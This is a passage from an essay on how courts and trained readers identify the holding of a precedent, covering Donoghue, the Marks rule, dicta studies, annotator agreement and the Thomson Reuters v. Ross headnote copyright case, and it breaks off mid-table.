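Every fact has several true descriptions. The thing that made Donoghue ill was a dead snail, but it was also a foreign body and a noxious substance. A reader who has decided that this fact was material still has to decide which description goes into the rule. Stone listed nine facts in *Donoghue* and wrote out a series of descriptions for each. Here are four of them, in shortened wording:

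| Fact | Descriptions, from narrow to wide | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What did the harm | Dead snail; any snail; any noxious foreign body; any noxious foreign element; any noxious element | 5 |
| What it came in | Opaque bottle of ginger beer; opaque bottle of any drink; any bottle of drink; any container of goods for human consumption; any container of goods for human use; any movable object; anything, including land and buildings | 7 |
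| Who was careless | Manufacturer selling nationally through retailers; any manufacturer; anyone paid to work on the object; anyone working on the object; anyone dealing with the object | 5 |
| What harm resulted | Physical injury; physical or nervous injury; any injury | 3 |

A reader builds a rule by picking one description from each row. This gives 5 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 525 possible rules, and every one fits the decision. The number grows quickly with more facts. Nine facts with only three descriptions each would produce 3⁹, or 19,683, rules.

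Later English judges chose among the descriptions in these rows one case at a time. In *Grant*, the Privy Council needed a description wide enough to cover underwear that had not been sealed in a container. In *Stennett*, the judge needed "anyone paid to work on the object" to cover a careless repairer. *Anns* extended the duty to buildings, but the House of Lords overruled it in 1990, refusing to let "any injury" include the cost of a defective house.

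The realists had also described a range of readings, but they attributed it mostly to what later judges wanted. On Stone's account, a judge who sincerely wants to obey *Donoghue* and has no stake in the result still has to choose a description for each fact. Stone also distinguished two senses of "ratio". One is the reasoning that led the court to its decision, which a historian could discover, and the other is the rule that binds later courts. Discovering how Lord Atkin reasoned does not determine how widely his decision applies.

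The figure of 525 counts logical possibilities, as Stone knew, and most of them are not defensible. Nobody could justify making manufacturers liable for snails but not for mice. If the material facts are those that matter to justifying the decision, as Lücke (1989) proposed in *Ratio Decidendi*, the narrowest descriptions are excluded. The three majority speeches give serious support to about four rules: Lord Thankerton's point about sealed goods that nobody can inspect, Lord Macmillan's rule about food and drink, Lord Atkin's proposition about manufacturers, and the neighbour principle. Some lawyers, including one quoted in an Insurance Institute of London handout, would exclude the neighbour principle, but that still leaves three.

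### When the majority's judges give different reasons

When no single explanation for a US Supreme Court decision has the support of five of the nine justices, the holding under *Marks v. United States* (1977) is the position "taken by those Members who concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds".

The rule works when one position fits inside another. *Marks* concerned a 1966 decision that protected an allegedly obscene novel. Three justices thought the government could ban a book only if, among other conditions, it had no social value at all. The others who voted to protect the novel would have protected every book those three would, and more, so the three justices' test was the narrowest and counted as the holding.

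*Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972) does not have this structure. Oregon allowed juries to convict by ten votes to two, and the Court had to decide whether the Sixth Amendment permitted this.

| Justices | Must federal juries be unanimous? | Must state juries be unanimous? |
|---|---|---|
| Four in the plurality | No | No |
| Justice Powell | Yes | No |
| Four dissenters | Yes | Yes |

Oregon won by five votes to four. But five justices thought the Sixth Amendment required jury unanimity, and eight thought it required the same of state and federal courts. Together, these two majority positions imply that Oregon should have lost.

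It is hard to say whether Powell's opinion was the narrowest, because the wording of *Marks* does not settle whether to compare results or reasoning. Powell would have allowed fewer divided verdicts than the plurality, so his result was narrower. But his reasoning was not a narrower version of theirs, because he relied on the idea that one constitutional right can mean different things in state and federal courts, which the other eight justices rejected.

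The Court faced this problem in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), after a Louisiana jury convicted Ramos of murder by ten votes to two. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues on this point, wrote that *Apodaca* had never supplied a binding rule, since one justice cannot commit the Court to a proposition the Court has rejected. Three dissenters thought *Apodaca* bound later courts at least to its result. Justices Sotomayor and Kavanaugh treated *Apodaca* as a precedent and voted to overrule it, without making clear which opinion they thought controlled. Justice Thomas reached the same outcome on a different constitutional ground. The Court overruled *Apodaca* without a majority agreeing on what it had held.

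The justices had avoided the problem before. In 2003 they endorsed Justice Powell's position on diversity in *Bakke* without deciding whether his lone opinion had been binding. In *Hughes v. United States* (2018) they again resolved the underlying dispute without revisiting *Marks*. Federal appeals courts have divided. The Ninth Circuit and the District of Columbia Circuit apply *Marks* only when one opinion is a logical subset of another, and otherwise tend to adopt the opinion they find most persuasive. Most of the rest treat the narrowest opinion as binding whenever they can identify one, even if it conflicts with the others. A trial judge in one region may therefore have to follow an opinion that a judge elsewhere can ignore.

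English courts do not use the *Marks* rule, and it would not have identified a single holding in *Donoghue*, because neither Lord Thankerton's reason nor Lord Macmillan's is narrower than the other. Lord Thankerton's covers a sealed tin of paint but not an unwrapped loaf of bread, and Lord Macmillan's covers the loaf but not the paint.

### Courts that define a holding differently

Judges can also agree about everything an opinion contains but disagree about how much of it binds, because their courts use different tests. Tyler found that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, does not require a ruling to have affected the outcome in order to bind. In *Johnson* (2001), where Judges Tashima and Kozinski argued over the word "necessary", four judges proposed that a ruling should bind if the court resolved "an issue germane to the eventual resolution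 of the case" after reasoned consideration in a published opinion.

The court adopted this approach in *Barapind v. Enomoto* (2005). A treaty allowed people accused of political offences to resist extradition. In an earlier case about a member of the Irish Republican Army, the court had set out a two-part test for such offences. It had ruled that the man failed the first part but explained the second part anyway. Nearly twenty years later, a trial court and a three-judge panel treated that explanation as dictum, but a larger panel held that it was the law of the circuit.

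Tyler illustrates the difference with *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014). The US president can fill certain posts without the Senate's approval while the Senate is in recess. The Supreme Court ruled that this power extends to breaks within a Senate session and to posts that were already vacant when the break began, but that a three-day break is too short, so the appointments in the case were invalid. The first two rulings favoured the side that lost. They are therefore dicta in a court that requires a holding to be necessary to the outcome, but holdings under the Ninth Circuit's test. A model that summarised the case accurately would still need to know which test applied before it could classify those rulings.

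The test seems to affect what judges do. Tyler collected 408 published Ninth Circuit decisions from 1993 to 2013 that depended on whether to defer to a statement in one of the court's earlier cases. From 2002, the year after *Johnson*, judges followed the earlier statement more often and dismissed it as dictum less often. Judges in the Second and Fifth Circuits, which kept the necessity test, did not start following precedent more often. Ninth Circuit judges also began distinguishing more cases on their facts, and one told Tyler that the new rule had not restricted her much because she could often find a distinction. The sample includes only decisions where judges used words like "dictum", so it may miss cases where they quietly ignored an earlier remark.

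Some Ninth Circuit judges want to abandon the test, which makes well-reasoned dicta binding. In *Stein v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2024), Judge Forrest described how the court had once labelled a rule about whistleblower lawsuits "jurisdictional" without explaining why, then repeated the label in a later case with almost no analysis. When the question came up again, a three-judge panel felt obliged to follow those cases despite the tension with Supreme Court decisions. In a 2021 Ninth Circuit case, Judge VanDyke complained that the majority had added a ruling about a hypothetical state court decision, which he said showed how judges could abuse the test.

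Even courts that require a holding to be necessary do not use the word consistently. Tyler finds four meanings in recent Supreme Court opinions. A ruling may be necessary because the facts and the outcome cannot be stated without it, because it was the main reason for the outcome, because its opposite would have changed the outcome, or because it was a step in the court's reasoning. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), two justices disagreed about whether a central ruling was necessary, and so whether it was law. The case concerned a law that penalised Americans who did not buy health insurance. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress could not impose the requirement under its power over commerce but could under its power to tax. He considered the commerce ruling necessary because he would not otherwise have reached the tax question. Justice Ginsburg called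 it a "Commerce Clause essay" that had no effect on the result.

The same sort of argument arose in 2026. 600 Camp's *Dicta Dicta* (2026) recounts that the Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear an employee benefits dispute after a judge argued that the Supreme Court had distanced itself from remarks in one of its earlier opinions. The judge added that the Court could not have "overruled" the remarks because they were dicta.

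### Orders that bind with little explanation

The Supreme Court can pause a lower court's ruling while an appeal continues. It usually issues these interim orders without a hearing, and often with little or no reasoning. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, in May 2025, it let President Trump keep members of two federal employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Two months later, *Trump v. Boyle* raised the same issue over three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Lower courts had put them back in office, but the Supreme Court paused their reinstatement while the case continued, writing that *Wilcox* controlled. It added that interim orders do not settle who should finally win, but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

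The law professor Stephen Vladeck, in *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, points out that the lower courts in *Boyle* did not ignore *Wilcox* but distinguished it, on grounds he finds entirely plausible. He thinks that whether a case counts as "like" another will often depend on the judge, particularly when judges have to guess why the Court granted the earlier order. Stone's argument is strongest for unexplained orders, because a judge has only the facts and the result, without speeches like those that narrowed the possible rules in *Donoghue* from 525 to about four.

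In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided in August 2025, a divided Supreme Court gave little reasoning. William Young, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, had ordered the government to restore cancelled research grants, although the Supreme Court had paused a similar order about education grants in April. Four justices would have paused all of Judge Young's ruling and four would have paused none of it. Justice Barrett's vote paused the part about the grants and left in place the part about the government's underlying guidance. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court's decisions, including interim orders, are precedents that command respect in lower courts. Judge Young later apologised from the bench, saying he had not understood that emergency orders were precedents.

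These orders have become frequent. Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government*, counts 32 emergency applications by the administration in President Trump's second term, with 233 lawsuits active at the end of March 2026. The officials involved also vary. Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* lists an October 2025 application to remove the head of the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. *Wilcox* gives little indication of whether she is "like" a member of an employment board.

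### Kozel on theories of interpretation

The American law professor Randy Kozel argues in *The Scope of Precedent* (2014) that disagreement about a precedent's scope comes from disagreement about what courts are for. The US Supreme Court insists that it may disregard dicta, and in 2013 it wrote that having once called a tomato a vegetable did not oblige it to deny forever that a tomato is a fruit. In other cases it defers to detailed instructions and general frameworks that go far beyond the result of the earlier case, such as the warnings that police must give suspects. Kozel concludes that the words "holding" and "dictum" do not explain the difference, and that a judge has to ask why holdings deserve deference, which depends on a wider theory of legal interpretation.

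Kozel considers how several theories of constitutional interpretation affect the reading of precedent. Originalists think the Constitution's meaning was fixed when it was adopted, so they have reason to read mistaken precedents narrowly to limit the damage. Common law constitutionalists think constitutional law should develop gradually from past decisions. They need to read precedents broadly, because precedent is their main restraint on judges. Conventionalists, who follow the present consensus among lawyers, have similar reasons to read them broadly. Pragmatists look at consequences, and may defer to a dictum because people have made plans around it. A theory doesn't always settle how broadly its followers read precedent. Some originalists value original meaning because they expect good results from it, and they might keep a broad framework if abandoning it would do great harm.

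On this view, two judges could agree about every sentence in an opinion, including its facts and reasoning, and still disagree about what binds them. Kozel considers a system in which the Supreme Court reads its own precedents narrowly, to avoid entrenching mistakes, but expects lower courts to read them broadly, to keep the law uniform. Some sentences in a Supreme Court opinion would then bind trial judges but not the Supreme Court itself.

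Kozel writes mainly about the US Supreme Court and the Constitution, so his argument has less force for a case like *Donoghue*, where judges have no constitutional text to weigh against the precedent. Even there, a judge who thinks Parliament should make new law has a reason to read the case narrowly. A broader worry is that precedent exists partly to restrain judges who disagree about theory, and it cannot do this well if each judge's theory decides how much of a case binds. Kozel recognises this problem and calls for judges to state their premises openly and apply them consistently. His later book chapter, *Scope of Applicability* (2017), still calls the distinction between holding and dictum a useful starting point.

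### Whether most cases are easy

Many lawyers would answer Stone and Kozel that most precedents cause no trouble. Hart argued in 1958 that general words have a settled core of meaning and doubtful cases around it, so a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Frederick Schauer made a related point about American constitutional law in *Easy Cases* (1985). When the law is clear, people follow it or settle, so their disputes never reach an appeals court. Law students then read the hardest appeals, because easy ones are dull to teach, and come to think that every case is like *Donoghue*.

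Even *Donoghue* has a clear core. The table applies the four rules that have support in the speeches to five possible claims.

| Claim | Sealed goods | Food and drink | Manufacturer's duty | Neighbour principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse in an opaque bottle of milk | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Burns from ointment in a sealed tin | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dermatitis from unsealed underwear | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
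| Wheel falls off a badly repaired van | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Illness from a drink made with all reasonable care | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A lawyer can advise the milk company or the careful drinks maker without choosing among the four rules. All four also imply that the lack of a contract does not defeat the claim, which was the main point in dispute in 1932. Someone who told a client that *Donoghue* made careful manufacturers liable would be wrong. So the range of defensible holdings has limits, and researchers can measure how often trained readers disagree within it.

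The reply answers anyone who concludes from Stone that a case can mean whatever a judge likes. It supports the idea that each case has one correct holding less well, because different rules can agree about most claims. Lawyers relying on a summary of Lord Macmillan's rule would give the milk company the same advice as lawyers relying on a summary of Lord Atkin's, but they would give the ointment maker the opposite advice. On Stone's view, a label should accept several holdings, reject the rest, and mark the ointment claim as undecided. Legal research also tends to concentrate on the doubtful claims in the middle of the table, since people rarely need to look up what *Donoghue* held when the claim is as clear as one about a mouse in milk.

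## Whether trained readers pick the same holding

Stone thought that a precedent fits many rules, and Schauer thought that most law is clear and only the hard cases appear in the books. Researchers can test how much lawyers disagree by giving several trained readers the same opinions, asking each to mark the holding independently, and comparing the answers. If the answers nearly always match, a developer can treat one of them as the correct label. If they often differ, a model can be marked wrong for an answer that a competent lawyer would give.

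### Agreement beyond chance

Most of an opinion is plainly not the holding, so two readers will agree about most paragraphs even when they disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose an opinion has 100 paragraphs, and each of two lawyers marks ten as containing the holding, with five in common. They agree about 90 paragraphs, the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did. If they had each marked ten at random, they would have agreed about 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

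κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the readers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two lawyers score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They agree on 90% of the opinion, but each marked only about half of what the other called the holding.

Few published figures measure how often readers agree on a holding, and most of the relevant ones come from related tasks. In 2017 Olga Shulayeva, Advaith Siddharthan and Adam Wyner reported on annotators who sorted sentences from law reports into principles cited from earlier cases, facts cited from earlier cases, and everything else. Different annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.65. When an annotator labelled the same sentences a second time, the kappa was 0.95. Because the annotators were more consistent with themselves than with each other, each probably had a settled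 but slightly different idea of what counts as a principle.

Grundler and colleagues reported much higher agreement, 0.96, for EU tax rulings, but the two annotators had written the guidelines together. Demir and Canbaz, by contrast, had to allow more than one label for some citations in their answer key.

### Experts labelling styles of reasoning

In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues gave a team of legal experts the harder task of labelling passages from historical US Supreme Court opinions by the judge's philosophy of law. The categories go back to a distinction Llewellyn drew in *The Common Law Tradition*. A judge writing in the formal style treats the law as a closed set of rules and deduces the answer from them, while one writing in the grand style treats the law as unfinished and asks whether a rule still makes sense. The study's subtitle describes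 the task as "at the edge of human agreement".

The researchers then gave language models the same written instructions the experts had received, and the models did poorly. Models did better after fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples the experts had labelled. The best was LEGAL-BERT, a small model already trained on a large collection of legal text.

One explanation is that the instructions did not contain everything the experts knew. People who label together develop unwritten habits for borderline passages, and a model can learn these from examples. If so, a fine-tuned model partly learns one team's habits, and another team with the same instructions might have labeled somewhat differently. The other explanation is that 2023 models were bad at following long instructions, and today's models would probably do better. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

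Thalken and colleagues also checked their labels against the work of prominent historians. They ran the fine-tuned model across the Court's history, and the resulting trends broadly matched the historians' accounts but suggested some refinements. This supports the labels more strongly than agreement within the team alone, because a team can agree on a mistake. Holdings have no equally neutral check. A researcher could look at whether later courts treated the marked passage as binding, but a rule theorist would object that later courts sometimes misidentify the holding.

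A style of reasoning is also different from a holding. Two lawyers could agree that Lord Atkin's neighbour passage is in the grand style, since he was looking for a general idea behind scattered rules, and still disagree about whether it binds. The study shows how hard it is for expert readers and models to label something abstract in an opinion, but it doesn't estimate how often lawyers disagree about what a case held.

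### How agreement can mislead

Instructions can produce agreement by settling in advance what counts as a holding. Annotators told to mark every sentence in which the majority announces a rule may agree very well, because "we hold that" is easy to spot. Annotators told to mark only propositions whose reversal would have changed the result may agree less, because they have to decide what else to hold fixed. A higher kappa in the first group would show that its instructions were easier to follow, not that a stated rule is what binds.

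Annotators can also agree on a passage while disagreeing about the law. If two lawyers both mark the paragraph of *Donoghue* where Lord Atkin states the manufacturer's duty, they will count as agreeing completely. But if they are asked whether the case covers soap, one may follow Lord Atkin and say yes, and the other may follow Lord Macmillan and say no. Most annotation studies label sentences or paragraphs, so they would miss this disagreement. Asking the lawyers to decide a few new claims would reveal it.

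Low agreement can come from vague instructions, readers who lack the training, or opinions that leave the holding open. Having each reader label some passages twice, as Shulayeva and colleagues did, helps rule out carelessness but not these causes.

The choice of cases may matter more than any of this. A random sample of appeals would include many with one issue, one opinion and one argument, and lawyers would probably agree on the holding in most of them. A sample from law school casebooks would overstate disagreement, for the reason Schauer gave. A kappa for holdings therefore describes agreement for a particular set of readers, instructions and cases, and it is unsafe to assume the same value for other kinds of opinions.

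### How West writes a headnote

Far more money has been spent arguing in court about whether trained readers pick the same holding than measuring how often they do. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the largest legal research services. Westlaw's editors have written about 28 million headnotes, and in 2020 Thomson Reuters sued a startup, Ross Intelligence, for using some of them to train an AI search engine. Ross's main defence was that a headnote only transcribes what a court has said. Thomson Reuters replied that writing one takes judgement.

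In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the guidelines that Westlaw's editors must follow. A headnote states the law "in the abstract" or the outcome that the law requires on the facts. Editors keep it separate from statements of fact and the court's reasoning. They include only the essential facts and keep the headnote within 800 characters where possible. They generally follow the court's own language, but each headnote must make sense to someone who does not have the opinion.

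The first guideline lets an editor write either the law in the abstract, which is roughly the rule the court stated, or the result on the facts, which is roughly the holding if only the court's decision binds. These reflect two of the rival accounts of a holding.

An editor may also write several headnotes for one case. Ross's lawyer told the appeals court that one five-page opinion had ten. For *Donoghue*, an editor could write one headnote for the neighbour principle and another for the manufacturer's duty without deciding which of them binds. A headnote records a point of law that an editor thought worth listing. Developers may use headnotes as labels for holdings, but the guidelines do not require headnotes to identify holdings.

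### Ross's training memos

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer. They wanted a search engine that would take a legal question in ordinary language and return quotations from opinions. To train it, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because the two companies were competitors.

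Ross then paid a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. As Montgomery-Reeves described them, each memo had one legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The drafters labelled each passage in one of four ways:

- **Great:** it answered the question completely.
- **Good:** it mostly answered the question.
- **Topical:** it answered the question to some extent.
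- **Irrelevant:** it did not answer the question.

Every memo had to include at least one passage of each kind. The drafters took thousands of their questions from Westlaw headnotes. A LegalEase guide explained how to turn a headnote into a question and told them not to just copy and paste.

The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so a Westlaw editor had already done much of the labelling. The editor chose a passage and wrote a headnote from it, a drafter turned the headnote into a question, and the same passage became the best answer. Nearly any lawyer would agree that the passage answered the question, since the question came from it. Even perfect agreement on labels like these would not show that lawyers agree about what the case held.

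The four labels also measure whether a passage answers the question, not whether it binds. For the question "Must people take care to avoid injuring those they ought to have in mind?", Lord Atkin's neighbour passage would be a great answer under every theory of precedent, including those that treat it as dictum. A well-written dissent could be a great answer too. This design is reasonable for a search engine, whose user will go on to read the opinion, but it would be a poor one for a model that has to state the holding itself.

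### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Copyright protects only original work, and nobody can own the text of an American judicial opinion, so Thomson Reuters had to show that its headnotes added something original. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought this depended on how much each headnote's wording overlapped with the opinion's, and left the question to a jury. The trial was due in August 2024, but he postponed it shortly beforehand after studying the material again.

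In February 2025, Judge Bibas reversed much of his earlier ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025). A comparison with sculpture persuaded him. Nobody can copyright a block of raw marble, but a sculptor who makes a statue from it by "choosing what to cut away and what to leave in place" can copyright the statue. An editor similarly chooses which words of a long opinion to keep, and that choice expresses the editor's idea of the important point of law. On this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes the court word for word is original, because the editor chose which sentence to quote.

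Bibas did not rely on this when he counted the headnotes Ross had infringed. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes and asked the judge to rule on two batches without a trial. He left one batch, of 5,367, for the jury. For the other, of 2,830, Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the question, headnote and opinion for each of these. He ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243, where the question so clearly followed the headnote and not the opinion that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying.

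Differences in wording between a headnote and the opinion were evidence of where the questions had come from. If a headnote quotes the court exactly, nobody can tell from the words whether a drafter copied the headnote or the opinion. So the 2,243 headnotes come from a batch in which editors had departed from the court's language. They are not a fair sample of Westlaw's headnotes and do not show how often editors depart from the court's language.

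The real headnotes are under seal, so Bibas made up a headnote for a 1991 Supreme Court case on copyright in telephone directories. The Court wrote that "original" means "only" that the author created the work independently and that it has "at least" some minimal creativity. In Bibas's headnote, originality means that the work was independently created and has some minimal creativity. Most lawyers would accept this as a fair summary, but it leaves out "only", which made clear that the law requires nothing more. It would be easier to argue from the headnote than from the Court's sentence that a work must also be novel.

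Bibas also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. He thought the headnotes were "not that creative", and Ross's users never saw them. Both points favoured Ross, but Bibas gave more weight to Ross's use of the headnotes to build a commercial rival to Westlaw and to the likely harm to Thomson Reuters's markets.

### The argument that a point of law allows few wordings

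Ross appealed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, lists the first question on appeal as whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable. This wording favours Ross because it assumes that the holding is already in the opinion and the editor only repeats it. In its brief, quoted by Law360, Ross objected that under Bibas's reasoning, a sentence nobody can own inside an opinion becomes property as soon as someone copies it out.

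Its supporters also relied on the merger doctrine. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. If an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, protecting those expressions would in practice protect the idea, so the law protects neither. Bibas had rejected this defence in one sentence, writing that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions".

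Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a brief from six developers of legal software, disputed that sentence. A headnote has to be short and accurate, which rules out most possible wordings. The developers asked why Westlaw would tell its editors to follow the court's language if many other wordings would do. They compared an editor to a census taker, who works hard to count a population but does not create the figure.

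They also reversed the sculptor comparison, arguing that the judge is the sculptor and the opinion is already a finished work full of precise details. An editor is like an artist who copies particular parts of the statue as exactly as possible, choosing "parts that would stand out to anyone trained in art".

That last phrase implies that the same parts stand out to everyone with the right training. If so, a single correct label makes sense, but the developers offered no measurements to support the claim. Their point about the court's language is better, but editors may keep to the court's words because later courts will argue about those words, not because no others would be accurate. The argument is weakest for the 2,243 headnotes that Bibas ruled on, because the editors had evidently found other ways to word them.

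### The appeal

Three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, heard the case on 11 June 2026. In the transcript, Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), they discuss a headnote that Ross had put forward as close to a straight copy of the opinion. Judge Bove pointed out that the editor had "thought about what was salient", taking three sentences from a paragraph and leaving out the citations and the text in between. Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, answered that "the goal is to copy the judicial opinion as close as possible", but Judge Bove did not think the example showed that.

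Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, argued the opposite of what the software developers claimed. If everyone in the room had to write a headnote for the same case, she told the judges, "we would probably do it differently". Her remark is little better as evidence about trained readers than the developers' phrase about artists, because both are lawyers' assertions in a case where the answer suited their clients. Cendali also did not distinguish between wording the same point differently and choosing a different point.

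On 29 September 2026 the court upheld Bibas's ruling. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that Thomson Reuters's materials "possess a creative spark" and that Ross's use of them was not fair. According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a feed of case summaries, the panel rejected fair use because Ross's use was highly commercial and barely transformative, copied a substantial amount, and harmed both the value of the work and its potential markets.

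The decision is still disputed. In the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), Dave Hansen writes that the court "Gets Merger Wrong". Ross called the ruling the first by an appeals court on whether AI training is fair use and asked for more time to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since asked the full court to take the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

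### Choosing the words and choosing the point

An editor writing a headnote chooses which point of law to state and how to word it. The merger argument is about how many ways a given point can be worded, while the sculptor comparison is mainly about choosing the point. Both can be right, because a rule may have only a few accurate short statements even though an opinion contains many rules to choose from.

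Two editors can choose different points and word them differently without disagreeing about the law. They can word the manufacturer's duty quite differently and still give the same answer to every new claim about ointment, underwear or vans. They can also choose different points because one has room for three headnotes and the other for ten. Under copyright law, a work is original if its author made it independently with a little creativity, so two editors who separately wrote the same headnote could both have written something original. Trained readers could therefore agree almost all the time even though the court found a creative spark.

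Sometimes, though, changing the words changes the meaning. The Scottish headnote to *Donoghue* left soap out of Lord Atkin's rule, which would matter a great deal to a lawyer whose client was burned by soap. An annotation study that compared only the wording of the headnote and the rule might count them as a near match, and one that compared only the passages they came from would count them as identical.

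The ruling in *Ross* is a small test of the same kind. In the sentence that begins "We therefore hold", Montgomery-Reeves wrote that "Thomson Reuters's materials are copyrightable". The order under appeal covered 2,243 headnotes. Justia summarised the holding as being about Thomson Reuters's "editorial headnotes", which is narrower than "materials" but wider than those 2,243. Justia's wording is better than "materials" in one respect, because the court declined to address the originality of Westlaw's system for classifying cases by topic, which Ross had not challenged. But a headnote that quotes a court word for word is also an editorial headnote, and Bibas had left those out of his ruling. If a trial judge in Delaware had to rule on a word-for-word headnote, a reader who goes by the stated rule would be inclined to say that the decision binds the judge, and a reader who goes by what the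 result required would say that it does not.

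## Which view fits what courts do with past cases

A Delaware trial judge faced with a word-for-word headnote could in theory treat the broad wording of *Ross* as dictum and decline to follow it. American judges hardly ever do this with a higher court's wording. Klein and Devins (2013), in *Dicta, Schmicta*, found that federal appeals courts and state courts each did it in about 1 in 4,000 cases, and federal district courts (the trial courts) in about 1 in 2,000.

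### How often judges reject a dictum

Klein and Devins found nearly 14,000 cases that mentioned the distinction between holding and dictum, out of about 700,000 on Westlaw from 2008 to 2010. In about 220 of those 14,000, or roughly 1 in 64, a court refused to follow a higher court's directive because it regarded the directive as dictum.

The table uses the counts by court in Oregon Realtors' *What's Next*, an article from a trade association for estate agents.

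| Courts | Cases | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts | 80,421 | 20 | 1 in 4,021 |
| Federal district courts | 327,524 | 140 | 1 in 2,339 |
| State courts | 295,452 | 60 | 1 in 4,924 |

The state rate is closer to 1 in 5,000 than to the rounded figure in the original article, but both are tiny. Klein and Devins wrote that for most lawyers, seeing a court disregard a significant statement from a higher court as dictum will "literally be a once-in-a-lifetime experience".

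The rates depend heavily on the denominator. Most of the 700,000 cases probably involved no disputed dictum from a higher court, so the judges had nothing to refuse. A better denominator would include only cases in which a judge faced such a dictum and would otherwise have decided differently. That number is much harder to get, because judges rarely write that they would have preferred another result.

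### Whether the distinction is idle or works silently

One explanation is that the distinction between holding and dicta makes no practical difference, and lower courts follow whatever a higher court tells them. Klein and Devins lean toward this view, arguing that lower courts have given up much of their power to shape the law, so a higher court can rule on questions not before it and expect obedience. Kozel also observes that lower federal courts regularly follow the Supreme Court's broad pronouncements. As Capps notes, Kozel thinks the traditional view of the holding fails even as a description of what courts do. The counts support Kozel on this descriptive point.

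They also partly support the view that the stated rule is what binds, since these judges follow a higher court's words without asking whether the result required them. But a careful rule theorist would still separate the rule a court laid down from its passing remarks, so a judge who follows both goes further than the theory requires.

The other explanation is that the distinction between holding and dictum affects decisions without showing up in opinions. A judge who thinks a statement is dictum can leave it out of the opinion, or distinguish the earlier case on its facts, which is less of an affront to the higher court. In *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (2017), a follow-up study, Devins and Klein accept that judges may silently evade precedents they dislike. They quote a former clerk of the appeals judge Richard Posner, who recalled Posner telling his clerks that the adverse precedents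 they had found did not bind him, because he could distinguish the facts and ignore the dicta. A judge may also follow a dictum because it seems right, and is then counted the same way as a judge who felt bound.

In the same three years, lawyers' briefs referred to dicta 8,406 times in the federal appeals courts and 12,946 times in state appeals and supreme courts. Many of these references must concern the same court's earlier remarks or answer an argument from the other side, so they can't all be failed attempts to avoid following a higher court. Still, lawyers argue about dicta far more often than judges openly reject dicta, which makes it hard to believe that the disputes don't arise.

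Tyler's study of the Ninth Circuit is the best evidence that the distinction between holding and dicta affects how judges use precedent. Judges there treated precedent differently once the court began to widen its definition of a holding. In interviews, several remembered cases in which the definition had decided their view of an issue, and two had such cases pending. The cause of the change is less certain. It began three years before the court formally adopted the broad test, so the court may have been adopting a practice its judges already followed.

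Tyler's judges were also dealing with colleagues of equal rank, whereas Klein and Devins counted refusals to follow a higher court. The distinction may therefore matter a good deal between judges of equal rank but very little between a lower court and a higher one.

Federal courts must separate holdings from dicta when a state prisoner asks them to set aside a conviction. The prisoner must usually show that the state court went against clearly established federal law, which means only the Supreme Court's holdings. Judges may not rely on a dictum even if they find it persuasive. *Andrew v. White* (2025), the example in Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise*, shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. An Oklahoma jury had convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband after prosecutors presented extensive evidence about her sex life. The federal appeals court thought that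 a 1991 Supreme Court statement about evidence so prejudicial that it makes a trial unfair was not a holding. The Supreme Court disagreed because its 1991 decision had depended on the statement.

### District judges from 1932 to 2012

Devins and Klein's follow-up covers every way of resisting a precedent, not just calling part of it dictum. They randomly sampled 200 federal district court cases from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012 and used Shepard's Citations, whose editors label how each opinion treats the cases it cites. They compared the precedents that judges followed with those they distinguished, limited, criticised or questioned, and left out neutral citations. The table gives the figures for five of the nine years.

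| Year | Own appeals court: resisted | Own appeals court: followed | Share resisted | Supreme Court: resisted | Supreme Court: followed | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 8 | 10 | 44% | 35 | 23 | 60% |
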